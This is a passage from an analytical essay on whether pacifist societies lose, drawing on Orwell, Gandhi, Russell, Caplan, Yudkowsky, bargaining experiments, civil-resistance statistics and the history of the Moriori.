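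Suppose a region has 100 pacifist groups and 100 others, and in each generation conquest removes 5 per cent of the pacifist groups and none of the others. If the two kinds otherwise grow equally fast, 95 pacifist groups are left for every 100 others after one generation. To keep their share, the pacifist groups must outgrow the others by 5/95, or about 5.3 per cent, per generation. More generally, if conquest removes a fraction *d* of them, they must outgrow the others by *d*/(1 − *d*).

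| Pacifist groups removed per generation | Extra growth needed to keep their share | Surviving children per couple, if others have 2 | Share after ten generations without extra growth, starting from half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.02 | 47% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.11 | 37% |
| 20% | 25% | 2.50 | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 4.00 | 0.1% |

Couples could make up a loss of 5 per cent by having 2.11 surviving children instead of 2, but the extra children would need land, and pacifists cannot take it by force. The table also assumes that conquered groups disappear without being replaced. If the conquerors fill the empty land with five new groups, there are 95 pacifist groups to 105 others, and the pacifists must outgrow them by 10.5 per cent to catch up.

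Willingness to lose improves the pacifists' prospects in one way, because it keeps them from arming out of fear. Suppose there are 100 pacifist groups and 100 armed ones. If conquest removes 5 per cent of the pacifist groups and news of it frightens a tenth of the rest into arming, 85.5 pacifist groups and 109.5 armed ones remain, and the pacifists need about 28 per cent extra growth to keep their share. If none of them arm, they need only 5.3 per cent. Willingness to lose therefore stops violence from spreading by imitation, though not by conquest. It can also make conquest more common, because aggressors may attack more often once they know that nobody will resist. If 25 per cent of pacifist groups were conquered instead of 5 per cent, they would need 33 per cent extra growth, slightly more than the 28 per cent they needed when some of them armed.

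A creed can also spread after most of its followers have dropped the part that put them at a disadvantage. Schmookler quotes a rite of the Hospitallers, a Christian military order of the Crusades, in which the brightness of a sword stood for faith, its point for hope and its guard for charity. Christianity, which taught "Resist not evil", had by then spread widely among armed peoples, and only small minorities of Christians have since refused all fighting. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would the difficulty of refusing to fight.

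### Losing and being mistaken

The argument is strongest against the inference from "pacifist societies lose" to "pacifism is a mistake". Huxley explains in *Evolution and Ethics* that the plants that survive in a place are the fittest for its present conditions and "only in that respect". Grass, weeds and gorse were the fittest plants on the downs outside his window. The flowers in his garden were not worse flowers just because they would have died out within a century or two if nobody had maintained the wall.

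Huxley had given a more drastic example in a lecture at Oxford the year before, saying that if an ice age returned, the "fittest" plants might be increasingly stunted ones. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893) found parts of the lecture unclear but heartily agreed that people should not base their idea of right and wrong on how nature crushes whatever does not suit its surroundings.

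Huxley went further in the lecture and said that ethically good conduct is in every respect opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence. The critic Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that ethics "may get the worst of it" if it had to fight the universe. That is a reasonable prediction, but it gives no reason to think the ethics wrong. The philosopher John Dewey, in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), doubted that Huxley really believed the opposition was so complete. Huxley's own introduction supports Dewey, because in it he says that sympathy and self-restraint make a society stronger against its rivals and become ruinous only in excess. Most virtues therefore help a society to survive, at least up to a point, and strict pacifism is an unusual case.

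Some of the things pacifists value depend on who survives, even though survival doesn't make a principle right. "We must not kill" and "there should be less killing" are different aims. Suppose the Lowlanders refuse to fight and the Highlanders kill 300 of them. With more land and more men, the Highlanders then kill 300 people in the next valley. If the Lowlanders had fought, they would have stopped the Highlanders, with 100 deaths across both sides. By refusing, the Lowlanders have avoided killing anyone, but 500 more people have died.

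Yoder objected to calculations of this kind. According to Harder, he questioned whether people can foresee and manage the effects of their choices, and whether they know enough to set goals for a whole society. Governments have started many wars expecting quick victories that never came. But if people can't foresee the results of fighting, they can't be confident that refusing to fight does less harm. Some results are also fairly easy to foresee. For example, an army that has massacred people in two valleys is likely to do the same in a third.

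Yoder also doubted that effectiveness is the right measure of conduct at all. The argument for accepting defeat depends on this doubt, which no number of deaths can refute. He weakened his position slightly by writing elsewhere that "in the long run the right way is also the most effective". That is an empirical claim, so evidence can count against it.

### Orwell's question

George Orwell thought every pacifist was obliged to say whether they were prepared to see the Jews exterminated in the Second World War and, if not, how they would save them without fighting. In a January 1949 essay, republished by The Orwell Foundation, he wrote that he had never heard an honest answer from a western pacifist.

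Orwell thought Gandhi had given an answer. In Orwell's account, which relies on a book by Louis Fischer, Gandhi said in 1938 that the German Jews ought to commit collective suicide, saying this would have roused the world against Hitler. After the war he defended this view by saying they had been killed anyway and might as well have died significantly. In 1942 he admitted that non-violent resistance to a Japanese invasion might cost several million lives. Orwell argued that people who refuse to take life must often let lives be lost in some other way, and he respected Gandhi for saying so.

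Pacifism can endanger other people as well as pacifists. Being willing to die does not give someone the right to accept other people's deaths. A British pacifist in 1940 who was willing to live or die under Nazi rule was also taking a position on what would happen to Jews in Britain and across Europe.

Tolstoy had faced a milder version of this objection and replied that it is right to defend others "by your own breast", but that shooting people for their sake is murder. His position is consistent, and people who shield or hide others do save some of them, but this would not have stopped the German army. In an 1896 letter to Ernest Crosby, included in *Literature by Leo Tolstoy*, he also complained that people invent imaginary cases to justify killing, but pacifists could no longer give that answer after 1945, because the case was real.

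A pacifist can still say that the murderers are responsible for the murders, and that failing to stop a killing is not the same as committing one. Many people accept that distinction in some form, and it may be enough to defend the pacifist's conduct, but it does not help the victims.

Orwell's second criticism concerned Gandhi's methods. Gandhi believed in "arousing the world", which requires the world to hear about a protest. Orwell could not see how that would work in a country with no free press or right of assembly, where the regime's opponents disappear in the middle of the night. This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends non-violence because it works, but it matters much less to someone who refuses to kill whatever happens, because their refusal doesn't depend on anyone hearing about it.

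He added that in foreign policy pacifism either stops being pacifist or "becomes appeasement". Gandhi's appeal to the British does not quite fit either description. An appeaser gives up territory hoping to be left alone, but Gandhi told the British to give up theirs and then disobey whoever took it.

### Do people who care about something fight for it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, imagines in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* that fanatical invaders attack a country of highly rational people. He argues that the rational people can mount a defense if they agree on a policy in advance, although many readers would expect them to lose because each citizen would leave the fighting to others.

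Suppose the country has 1,000 people, and 300 of them will die if the Barbarians win. If 100 of them fight, the Barbarians will lose, but 40 soldiers and 20 civilians will die. Before anyone knows who will have to fight, each person has a 6 per cent risk of death with an army and a 30 per cent risk without one. Once they have chosen the soldiers, a soldier's risk is 40 per cent and a civilian's is about 2 per cent, so every soldier has a motive to run away. Yudkowsky thinks most such societies would find enough volunteers. If too few people volunteered, everyone could agree beforehand to choose soldiers by lottery and even to shoot deserters, because this gives each person the best chance of survival.

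He specifies that this holds so long as people "prefer, on the whole, fighting to surrender". Strict pacifists do not, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. It also leaves out the deaths of the Barbarians and any harm that killing them does to the killers.

Yudkowsky also writes that a rational person can fight to the death if they "care enough about what they're protecting". Caring that much explains why someone would be willing to die, but it doesn't show that they would be willing to kill, and Gandhi was asking the British to be willing to die without killing. If people most want to protect their own rule against killing, killing to defend it would break it.

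The essay is a much better answer to people who want the Barbarians stopped but want others to take the risk. It also suggests a fair test of pacifists' sincerity. People who refuse to fight but also refuse to hide a refugee or disobey an occupier are probably not putting their principles above their survival.

Yudkowsky says that a society unable to face the shock of war will have "failed that test of their society's existence", though he stops short of saying that it deserves to lose. A pacifist can agree that the society has failed this test but argue that it should be judged by a different one.

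An early commenter on *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* made the more practical objection that as a society becomes more rational, its ability to fight might get worse before it gets better. The commenter thought a country with the values of present-day Harvard would probably lose to thirteenth-century Mongolia if they were otherwise equal. Another commenter found this plausible but far from obvious, since more rational societies also have better science and richer economies. Pacifism could create a similar problem. A half-pacifist society might have enough fighters to start a war but too few to win it, and so suffer both the fighting and the defeat.

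### Choosing defeat for other people

Real societies are seldom unanimous. In July 1940, the same month as Gandhi's appeal to the British, his Congress party voted 91 to 63 to reject non-violence in defending India against invasion. Whichever way the vote had gone, dozens of delegates would have had to live with a policy they opposed, along with millions of people who had no vote.

The claim that "a society" may prefer defeat has a serious weakness, because a council that decides not to resist, as the Moriori council did in 1835, also decides for children and dissenters. Gandhi's appeal explicitly included children. Orwell noticed a similar problem in Gandhi's autobiography, where Gandhi was willing on three occasions to let his wife or a child die rather than give them animal food that a doctor had prescribed. He always let the patient decide, and none of them died. An adult can reasonably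 make such a decision, but a sick child is hardly free to choose broth over a revered father's principles.

Pacifists can reply that war treats dissenters and children at least as badly. Armies conscript people who do not want to fight, and Yudkowsky's own scheme includes shooting those who run. He himself thinks that the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid the Vietnam draft were right to. Children on both sides also die in wars that leaders chose without consulting them.

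The reply works well for conscription, but the two cases differ somewhat. A country at war can excuse people who refuse to fight and still defend them along with everyone else. A pacifist country can let dissenters arm themselves, but a few dozen people with rifles can't stop an invasion, so those who wanted protection will not get it. It could let them leave before the invaders arrive, if they have somewhere to go. As for children, most people think that parents should put a child's life ahead of their own principles, and pacifists who disagree need a reason that does not depend on the child having accepted those principles.

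Churches like Yoder's avoid part of this difficulty because Mennonites baptise only people old enough to choose their faith. Adults who join have accepted the risks, and they can leave if they change their minds. The case for accepting defeat is therefore much stronger for such a church than for a country, where most people never chose to belong.

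## Can refusing to fight leave a society better off?

Some advocates of non-resistance do not expect a society to lose by it. During the First World War, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a country could keep most of what it valued by letting an invader in and then refusing to obey. The American economist Bryan Caplan argues that governments predict the results of wars so badly that they would do better to stay out of them. Neither argument relies on an absolute rule against killing, so evidence about wars and invaders can support or weaken both.

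### Russell's undefended England

In *War and Non-Resistance* (1915), Russell judged conduct by its results and accepted force by the police, or by a council of nations strong enough to restrain an aggressor. Esteves, in *Bertrand Russell, The Utilitarian Pacifist*, therefore distinguishes him from Tolstoy, who thought violence wrong in itself. Russell asked what would happen if England spent a generation learning passive resistance, disbanded its army and navy, and announced that anyone could enter but nobody would obey a foreign order.

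Russell argued that Germany would first need an excuse to invade, and could no longer cite England's navy as one. The invading force could be small, and he thought its soldiers would behave better than those who had fought their way in, because they would have nothing to fear. When the Germans tried to govern, English officials, down to the humblest postman, would ignore them. The Germans might shoot a few of the more prominent ones but could not shoot them all, and they could not build a new administration from nothing. Teachers would ignore an order to teach in German, young men would refuse conscription, and dockers would strike if Germans tried to collect customs duties.

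Russell admitted that Germany could still demand tribute by threatening England's food supply. He guessed that the war would cost England £1,000 million, equivalent to £40 million a year at 4 per cent interest. England could pay Germany that much, plus everything it normally spent on its armed forces, and be no poorer than the war would leave it. The war cost Britain several times his estimate, which strengthens the comparison. But he had worked out what England could afford to pay, and a conqueror may demand more. He thought Germany could take at most the rent of England's land and natural resources, because taking wages would reduce production. But in 1943 Germany took about half of everything France produced.

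Russell's best evidence was Luxembourg's experience in the First World War. *The Ethics of War* (1915) points out that Luxembourg, which was too weak to resist, had escaped the fate of other occupied regions. Belgium fought, and German troops killed several thousand of its civilians in the first months. The contrast is good evidence that a small country may suffer less by giving way, but it does not show that giving way protects its independence. Luxembourg was free again in 1918 because other countries' armies had defeated Germany.

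Luxembourg also did not meet Russell's conditions. In *The War and Non-Resistance* (1915), a reply to a critic, he limited his doctrine to wars between "civilized states". He thought passive resistance needed a large population, public spirit and the power to organise, much as an army does. He excluded the Jews of Europe because they were a scattered minority almost everywhere. His argument was therefore meant for countries that could have defended themselves by force, and it offers little to small peoples who could not.

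### Caplan's three premises

Caplan would let people defend themselves against a criminal. He opposes war because armies endanger bystanders in ways that would put a policeman in jail, so his position is closer to anti-warism than to strict pacifism. In *The Common-Sense Case for Pacifism* (2010), he gives three premises:

1. The immediate harm of war is clearly awful. If a life is worth $5 million, 200,000 deaths do as much damage as losing a trillion dollars.
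2. The long-run benefits are very uncertain. Experts on foreign policy are much surer of their predictions than they should be.
3. A war is justified only if its long-run benefits are substantially larger than its short-run costs. Almost everyone thinks it wrong to kill one person and use their organs to save five, so a war should save more than five innocent lives for each one it takes.

Suppose a war will certainly kill 10,000 bystanders and has a 40 per cent chance of saving 100,000 people. It saves 40,000 on average, or four for each bystander killed, so it fails the test. At 60 per cent it saves six for each and passes. If nobody can tell a 40 per cent chance from a 60 per cent one before the war starts, the test will seldom clearly permit fighting.

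The second premise has the same weakness as Yoder's doubts about foresight, since the results of not fighting are uncertain too. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib cited Rwanda, where hundreds of thousands of people died in 1994 while other countries did not intervene. Caplan can answer that killing is worse than failing to save, which is the point of the organ example, but that answer fits a war of defence less well than a war fought for strangers. The bystanders a defending army endangers may be the people it protects, and they might accept a small risk from their own side to avoid a larger one from the invader.

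The first premise also fits some times and places better than others. Another reader, on Econlib (2010), observed that without large states, people might go to bed every night afraid of a raid before dawn. Occasional wars between states could be better than that.

The Warsaw Ghetto was the hardest test of Caplan's argument, which depends on surrender being less deadly than resistance. A reader asked whether the Jews who fought there in 1943 had done wrong, and Caplan answered that the rising had led to at least 150,000 civilian deaths without freeing Poland. Other readers noticed that he was describing the Warsaw Uprising of 1944 instead. In 1943 the Germans were already sending the people of the ghetto to death camps, so surrender would not have saved them.

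### What happens once aggressors know?

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Caplan in Marginal Revolution's *Bryan Caplan defends pacifism* (2011). He accepted that Britain might have done better as a pacifist country in 1914, but thought this unlikely for 1939. Like Arnold Kling in the same debate, he objected that aggressors would behave differently once they knew nobody would resist. Cowen thought Taiwan and Israel might then not survive, and a tyrant might conquer one African country after another.

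A small decision tree shows why both economists could be right. Suppose the Highlanders know in advance how the Lowlanders will respond to an attack.

- The Lowlanders are known to yield.
  - If the Highlanders attack, the Lowlanders lose 30 and the Highlanders gain 20.
  - If the Highlanders stay at home, neither side gains or loses anything.
- The Lowlanders are known to fight.
  - If the Highlanders attack, the Lowlanders lose 60 and the Highlanders lose 10.
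  - If the Highlanders stay at home, neither side gains or loses anything.

Once the Highlanders have crossed the border, the Lowlanders lose 30 by yielding and 60 by fighting. But the Highlanders gain by attacking only if the Lowlanders yield, so they have no reason to attack if they expect a fight. Being known to fight therefore saves the Lowlanders the 30 they would lose if they were known to yield.

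The threat to fight deters the Highlanders only if they believe it. If they think the Lowlanders will surrender once attacked because fighting would be worse, they will attack anyway. Wallace Forman, one of Caplan's readers on Econlib, compared national defence to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The best way to win is to let the other driver see you throw your steering wheel out of the window. Countries do something similar when they train soldiers to fight on even where surrender would save more lives.

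Real aggressors also make mistakes, so a people known to fight will sometimes have to. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a people known to fight and *b* the chance of an attack on one known to yield. The expected losses are 60*a* and 30*b*, so yielding is the better policy when *b* is less than 2*a*. In general, pacifism pays when it multiplies the risk of attack by less than fighting multiplies the loss. With *a* at 10 per cent, the expected losses are:

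| Chance of attack on a people known to yield | Expected loss if they yield | Expected loss if they fight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 15 | 6 |
| 100% | 30 | 6 |

An army also costs money in peacetime. If that cost is 3, a people known to fight loses 9 in total, and yielding is better as long as the chance of attack is below 30 per cent.

Caplan and Cowen disagree mostly about the size of *a* and *b*. Cowen thinks *b* would be very high. Caplan answered on Econlib that the effect "cuts both ways", because a government would struggle to persuade its people that a country famous for its pacifism threatened them. He also thinks that armed countries make *a* higher than it need be, because retaliation harms attackers but also angers people, who then look for a chance to attack. This is plausible, but *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* reports that,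 despite much research, it is unclear whether displaying aggression deters it.

In a discussion of Caplan's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that invaders usually kill to gain control, so they would kill less if nobody fought back, just as a burglar has less reason to hurt someone who hands over the money. Another replied that pacifism would probably lead to more empire-building, since nobody would resist conquest, though he added that democracies have less reason to conquer if they must give the conquered a vote. Yielding could well lead to fewer deaths in each conquest but more conquests.

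Aggressors can also deliberately change how much a society loses by fighting or surrendering. Tyre held out against Alexander the Great for seven months in 332 BCE, and he killed or enslaved most of the people he found there. When he reached Egypt later that year, the Persian governor, Mazaces, surrendered, and the country came to little harm. A conqueror who punishes resistance and spares those who surrender makes surrender the sensible choice for each city, which makes the next conquest easier.

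### Is a simple rule better than judgment?

Caplan concedes that some wars have good results overall. His answer to Cowen is that governments cannot identify these wars beforehand. Critics imagine a merciless aggressor whose defeat restores normal life, but in his reply on Econlib he lists six other situations that he considers at least as common:

- The government exaggerates a minor annoyance.
- It hides its own part in provoking the enemy.
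- Both governments sincerely believe that the other began the quarrel.
- One's own government is the aggressor.
- The aggressor is real, but its demands are limited.
- The aggressor is real, but defeating it would be very costly and would help a worse one.

Caplan added on Econlib (2011) that it is unfair to judge pacifism by Hitler alone, because every philosophy looks foolish when it performs worst. He wrote that he could equally say pacifism by any great power in 1914 would have prevented both Nazism and Soviet communism. He prefers to ask what would happen if pacifism were influential for a century. Daniel Kuehn, a reader, objected that this assumes away the problem, because pacifism would obviously work if it influenced everyone, but a policy has to cope with neighbours who reject it.

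Caplan is right that a simple rule can beat case-by-case judgment when people judge badly, but "never attack, and fight only if an army invades" is also a simple rule. It would prevent most of the mistakes on his list, because a government cannot easily invent an invasion when its own people can see whether one is happening. Several of his readers, including the economist Scott Sumner, made this case for Swiss-style armed neutrality. Caplan's strongest remaining objection is that even a defensive war endangers bystanders. That matters a great deal in a crowded city, but hardly at all if the defenders bomb an invasion fleet in mid-ocean, as one reader suggested.

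### Pacifists in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test how individuals, though not countries, treat an opponent who never hits back. In *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965), participants competed for a communication channel that both players needed, and either player could use electric shocks to force the other off it. The opponent was in fact programmed never to give a shock, and to keep asking for a fair turn even when it received them. Most participants continued to dominate the channel, including some who had not intended to at the start.

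Other experiments of the 1950s and 1960s had similar results: people who wanted to maximise their own winnings, or to beat the other player, took advantage of partners who cooperated whatever happened. In 1975, Michael Kuhlman and Alfred Marshello separated these motives by sorting students into cooperators, who wanted both players to do well, individualists, who cared only about their own score, and competitors, who wanted to win by as much as possible. The students then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators cooperated with a partner who always cooperated, while competitors exploited every partner. Individualists cooperated with a tit-for-tat player but exploited an unconditional cooperator. Pacifism's disadvantage compared with retaliation is therefore greatest against people who are merely self-interested, who are probably more common than people who enjoy winning for its own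 sake.

In 1967, Morton Deutsch and colleagues tested a strategy between pacifism and retaliation. They compared three programmed players. One answered attacks with generosity, another hit back, and a third protected itself without counter-attacking and rewarded cooperation. Partners cooperated most with the third player and exploited the generous one, especially when the rules encouraged them to compete. This suggests that a lack of protection invites exploitation more than a refusal to do harm does. A strict pacifist society could copy the third player only if it had some harmless means of defence, such as walls, hiding places or strikes.

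Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, looked for ways to protect the pacifist. He varied eight conditions, which together accounted for more than half of the variation in how opponents behaved. Opponents were less violent and less exploitative when:

- there was little human distance between them and the pacifist;
- they knew what the pacifist was trying to do;
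- they had to justify their behaviour afterwards;
- a third party was present who was not neutral.

Men and women used violence equally, but women were more likely to settle into a stalemate, which reduced their own winnings and the pacifist's.

An occupied people might be able to create some of these conditions by explaining itself to the soldiers, speaking their language and inviting foreign journalists. An aggressor can prevent most of them by using bombers instead of infantry, expelling the journalists and promising its soldiers that nobody will prosecute them. Reychler also found that two other factors predicted the outcome best: the opponent's image of the pacifist, and demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer how the experimenter expects them to behave. Officers tell soldiers how to behave, so soldiers ordered to be brutal may be much harder to influence than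 students in a laboratory.

Pacifists do better in some other settings. Mark Weber and Keith Murnighan reported in 2008 that when one member of a group always contributed to a common fund, the others tended to contribute more, and the consistent contributor often lost nothing by doing so. But the members of such a group share an interest in the fund, whereas an invader wants to take what the victim has.

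Offering the attacker something has mixed results. In two experiments, defenders could try to reduce an attack by handing over some of their money before the attacker decided how much to spend on taking the rest. This reduced attacks on average, but only some attackers became less aggressive, and others spent the gift on a stronger attack. The difference depended partly on how much the attackers cared about other people's earnings. Research by the psychologist Lennart Reddmann, described in Leiden University's *Give peace a chance* (2024), also found that offering a peaceful alternative can reduce aggression, though most of the benefit goes to the attacking side.

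### Would most people rather do nothing?

These experiments often gave players a reason to attack. According to Leiden University, people in the laboratory mostly attack when resources are scarce and they have no other way to gain. They usually leave strangers alone when they can.

Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, criticise theories in which two groups must either cooperate or fight. They describe the preemptive strike game, in which each of two players can attack at any time or do nothing until the game ends. Attacking slightly hurts the attacker, badly hurts the other player and prevents a counter-attack. In experiments, people divided into groups on trivial grounds were no more likely to attack a member of the other group than a member of their own, and they did not expect the other group to attack them.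 In another kind of game, participants could help their own group with or without harming the other, and they strongly preferred to help without doing harm.

An attacker in the preemptive strike game gains nothing except safety, so people who attack are probably afraid. Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi found in 2013 that players attacked much more often when the other player could attack them than when they faced a harmless player. This supports Russell's view that fear of other countries' armies helps to cause war. In the decision tree, a pacifist people gives others no reason to attack out of fear, but it makes attacking for gain more tempting.

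Real nations differ from groups formed on trivial grounds. Imada and Mifune report that Japanese and Chinese participants attacked Americans and each other more readily than they attacked their compatriots, while American participants made no such distinction. People also expect citizens of some countries to be more aggressive than they are. Neighbours could therefore attack a pacifist country because they don't believe it is pacifist, so it would need to make its lack of weapons obvious.

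Also, a preference for doing nothing protects a country only if the people who hold it, rather than leaders who expect to gain from a war, make the decisions.

### Why rulers need obedience

Russell wrote in *War and Non-Resistance* that "government is impossible without the consent of the governed". The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed that idea into a general theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler depends on other people to collect taxes, run trains and arrest crowds, and they obey from habit, fear of punishment, self-interest, a sense of duty or doubt that they could refuse. If enough of them stop, the ruler's power disappears. Sharp listed 198 ways to protest or stop cooperating, from public speeches to strikes, boycotts and rival governments.

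Sharp thought nonviolent resistance could succeed in several ways. Opponents might come to agree with the resisters, though he considered this rare. They might make concessions because the struggle was doing them too much damage. Or they might want to continue but find that nobody would carry out their orders. Only the first depends on the opponent's conscience, so Sharp's theory rests on a much less hopeful view of human nature than Gandhi's and does not require anyone to be a pacifist.

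Fear is the obvious problem, since a ruler who shoots some strikers may frighten the rest back to work. MacNair (2018) argues that rulers rely on repression because it has worked for them before, although they would be more secure if they governed well enough to win cooperation. Sharp answered that repression fails when people carry on despite it, and that they need training and discipline to do so, just as soldiers do. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any defeat by saying that the resisters gave up too soon.

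### How often civil resistance succeeds

The best-known evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Each campaign involved at least 1,000 people and counted as a success if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

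In 2020 Chenoweth published figures in the *Journal of Democracy* that extended the record to 2019.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns was 65 per cent in the 1990s and roughly halved over the next twenty years. It seems to have kept falling, as *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that early data for the 2020s suggested a rate of about one in six. The success rate of violent campaigns fell even more steeply in the 2010s, so the figures are no reason to think violence had become the better choice.

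Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the advantage of nonviolent campaigns mainly to their size. The average nonviolent campaign in their book had about 200,000 active participants and the average violent one 50,000, because old people, parents and cautious people can join a boycott but seldom join a guerrilla band. A large movement is also more likely to include relatives of the police and soldiers, who may then refuse to shoot. In the 1990s the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but in the 2010s only 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth also thinks that movements have relied too much on street marches and too little on strikes, and that rulers have learned how to divide them.

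One of the critics' three main objections to the data is that it leaves out movements that governments crushed before they reached 1,000 people. Suppose 200 nonviolent movements begin, the police break up 100 of them early, and 50 of the rest succeed. The recorded success rate is 50 per cent, but a new movement's chance of success is only 25 per cent. The data also leaves out early defeats of violent groups, so counting them for both methods would not necessarily remove the difference in success rates.

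People also choose their methods to suit their circumstances. If they take up arms mainly where the government is too brutal for protests, violent campaigns will fail more often simply because they face stronger or more ruthless opponents. Chenoweth and Stephan allowed for measurable differences between countries, such as how democratic they were, but nobody can measure everything that leads people to choose violence or protest.

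The most important objection for pacifists is that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots or had armed groups fighting alongside them. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots and similar unarmed violence were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argues that putting campaigns with some violence in a separate category removes much of the advantage credited to nonviolence. Chenoweth answers that violent fringes usually harm a movement by frightening away supporters. Whoever is right, hardly any of these campaigns consisted of people who rejected all violence on principle, and few would have refused help from soldiers who changed sides.

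### When the ruler is foreign

Lyubansky (2014) states in *Is Nonviolence Effective* that nonviolence has worked better than violence against both foreign occupation and repressive governments. But in Chenoweth and Stephan's figures, nonviolent campaigns had a large advantage against home governments and only a slight one in struggles against occupation or for self-determination. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, though violent ones rarely did either (4 of 41).

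A foreign ruler is harder to influence because its soldiers have no relatives in the crowd and its taxes, officials and political support come from elsewhere. Events after 1915 tested several parts of Russell's invasion scenario.

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to collect unpaid reparations. The German government called for passive resistance, and miners, officials and railway workers refused to cooperate, much as Russell had imagined. The French brought in their own railwaymen and expelled people who disobeyed. Germany printed money to support the strikers, which made its inflation catastrophic, and called off the resistance in September. Although Germans suffered enormously, the resistance denied France an easy victory. The occupation brought France less than it had hoped, Germany's creditors agreed to more lenient terms in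 1924, and the troops left the Ruhr the next year.

In 1942, Norway's pro-Nazi government ordered teachers to join a new organisation that would bring Nazi ideas into schools, and most of them refused. The authorities arrested about 1,100 and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic, but the rest held out and the government abandoned the plan. The teachers stopped the Nazis from taking control of the schools but could not end the occupation, which lasted until Germany's defeat in 1945.

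Luxembourg was Russell's best example of the advantages of not resisting. He predicted that an occupier would give up conscription "in despair" after shooting a few young men. When Germany announced conscription in Luxembourg in August 1942, a general strike spread across the country. The Germans executed 21 people within days, the strike ended, and they conscripted more than 10,000 Luxembourgers. Several thousand of them hid or deserted, so the refusal had some effect, but Germany did not care about appearances and did not give up conscription.

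How much an occupier depends on the people it rules explains much of the difference. Suppose again that the Highlanders occupy the Lowlanders' valley. They collect a tribute of 10 a year if everyone obeys, and their garrison costs 2 a year. They also get R a year from things that need no Lowland labour, such as a mine they work themselves. If a share *s* of the Lowlanders obey, the occupation earns 10*s* + R − 2 a year.

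| Income that needs no Lowland labour (R) | Share of Lowlanders who must disobey before the occupation loses money |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 80% |
| 1 | More than 90% |
| 2 or more | Impossible |

Civil resistance can therefore defeat an occupier who wants taxes, workers or recruits, provided that nearly everyone takes part and the occupier weighs its losses against its gains. It may also deter attackers who foresee it. Sharp proposed that countries prepare for civil resistance in peacetime, so that a potential invader would know it could not govern the population. In the decision tree, such preparation would reduce what the Highlanders gain by attacking people who will not fight, and if the gain fell below zero, they would not attack. For a strict pacifist society, civil resistance is the only means of deterrence that doesn't depend on other people's weapons.

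### When the invader wants only the land

Refusing to work or obey gives a people no leverage over an invader who wants them gone. Russell treated this case separately in *The Ethics of War*, where he defined a "war of colonization" as one meant to drive out a whole population and replace it with another, citing the conflicts of Europeans with American Indians and Maoris. He did not suggest that the victims could have saved themselves by passive resistance. He even thought such wars had been justified where the colonisers' civilisation was much superior. According to Esteves, he moved away from this view as the First World War went on.

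Russell believed that these wars belonged to the past. Within thirty years, Germany had invaded Poland and the Soviet Union with plans to clear much of the land for German settlers. His distinction between civilised states and others was therefore a poor guide to where non-resistance is safe. The invader's aims are a better guide, but people may not learn them until they have already let the invader in.

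Nonviolent methods can still save lives in such a case, because people can hide or escape, and outsiders can help them. Philip Hallie's *Lest Innocent Blood Be Shed* (1979) describes French villagers who sheltered Jews from the Nazis without weapons. Lyubansky credits the villagers with saving hundreds of people. But hiding depends on having neighbours whom the invader does not also want to remove.

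The decision tree also changes if yielding means losing the land and most of the people. The Lowlanders might then lose 90 by yielding and 60 by fighting, so fighting would be better even after the attack had begun. A policy of yielding would leave them worse off unless it made an attack at least a third less likely.

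## What has happened to societies that refused to fight?

Of the well-recorded cases, the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, come closest to a test of strict pacifism in a whole society. They had kept a law against killing for centuries when they faced invaders who wanted their land. The Moriori outnumbered the invaders and had time to debate what to do, and they decided to keep the law. Over the next thirty years, their numbers fell by more than nine-tenths.

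### Nunuku's Law

The Moriori are Polynesians whose ancestors reached the Chatham Islands sometime between 1000 and 1500. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) contains an account of Moriori history agreed between Moriori and the Crown. In that account, fighting broke out among the settlers, and an elder called Nunuku, who had relatives on both sides, told them never to kill again. Men could still fight with wooden staffs, but only until one of them bled. Nunuku cursed anyone who disobeyed with the words "may your bowels rot".

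Each generation of Moriori renewed their law against killing in a ceremony. They kept their old weapons on an altar, and a father would take one down, hand it to his son and explain that people had once used it to kill. The boy would then put it back. Moriori shunned anyone who broke the law.

All nine Moriori tribes kept the law strictly, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, and this may be one reason their numbers grew to about 2,000. The law lasted 24 generations. Among New Guinea gardeners, who did fight, about a tenth of clans disappeared every 25 years, by the estimate given earlier. At that rate, a clan would have had only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 24 generations. Nobody knows how many Moriori groups died out, but the law probably served them well as long as everyone within reach obeyed it.

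Outsiders first arrived in 1791, when a British crew shot and killed a Moriori man in a quarrel over fishing nets. According to Te Ara, the elders thought their own people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting visitors. The sealers who came next slaughtered the seals, which the Moriori needed for food and clothing, and brought diseases to which the islanders had no immunity. By 1835 there were fewer than 1,700 Moriori.

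### The landings of 1835

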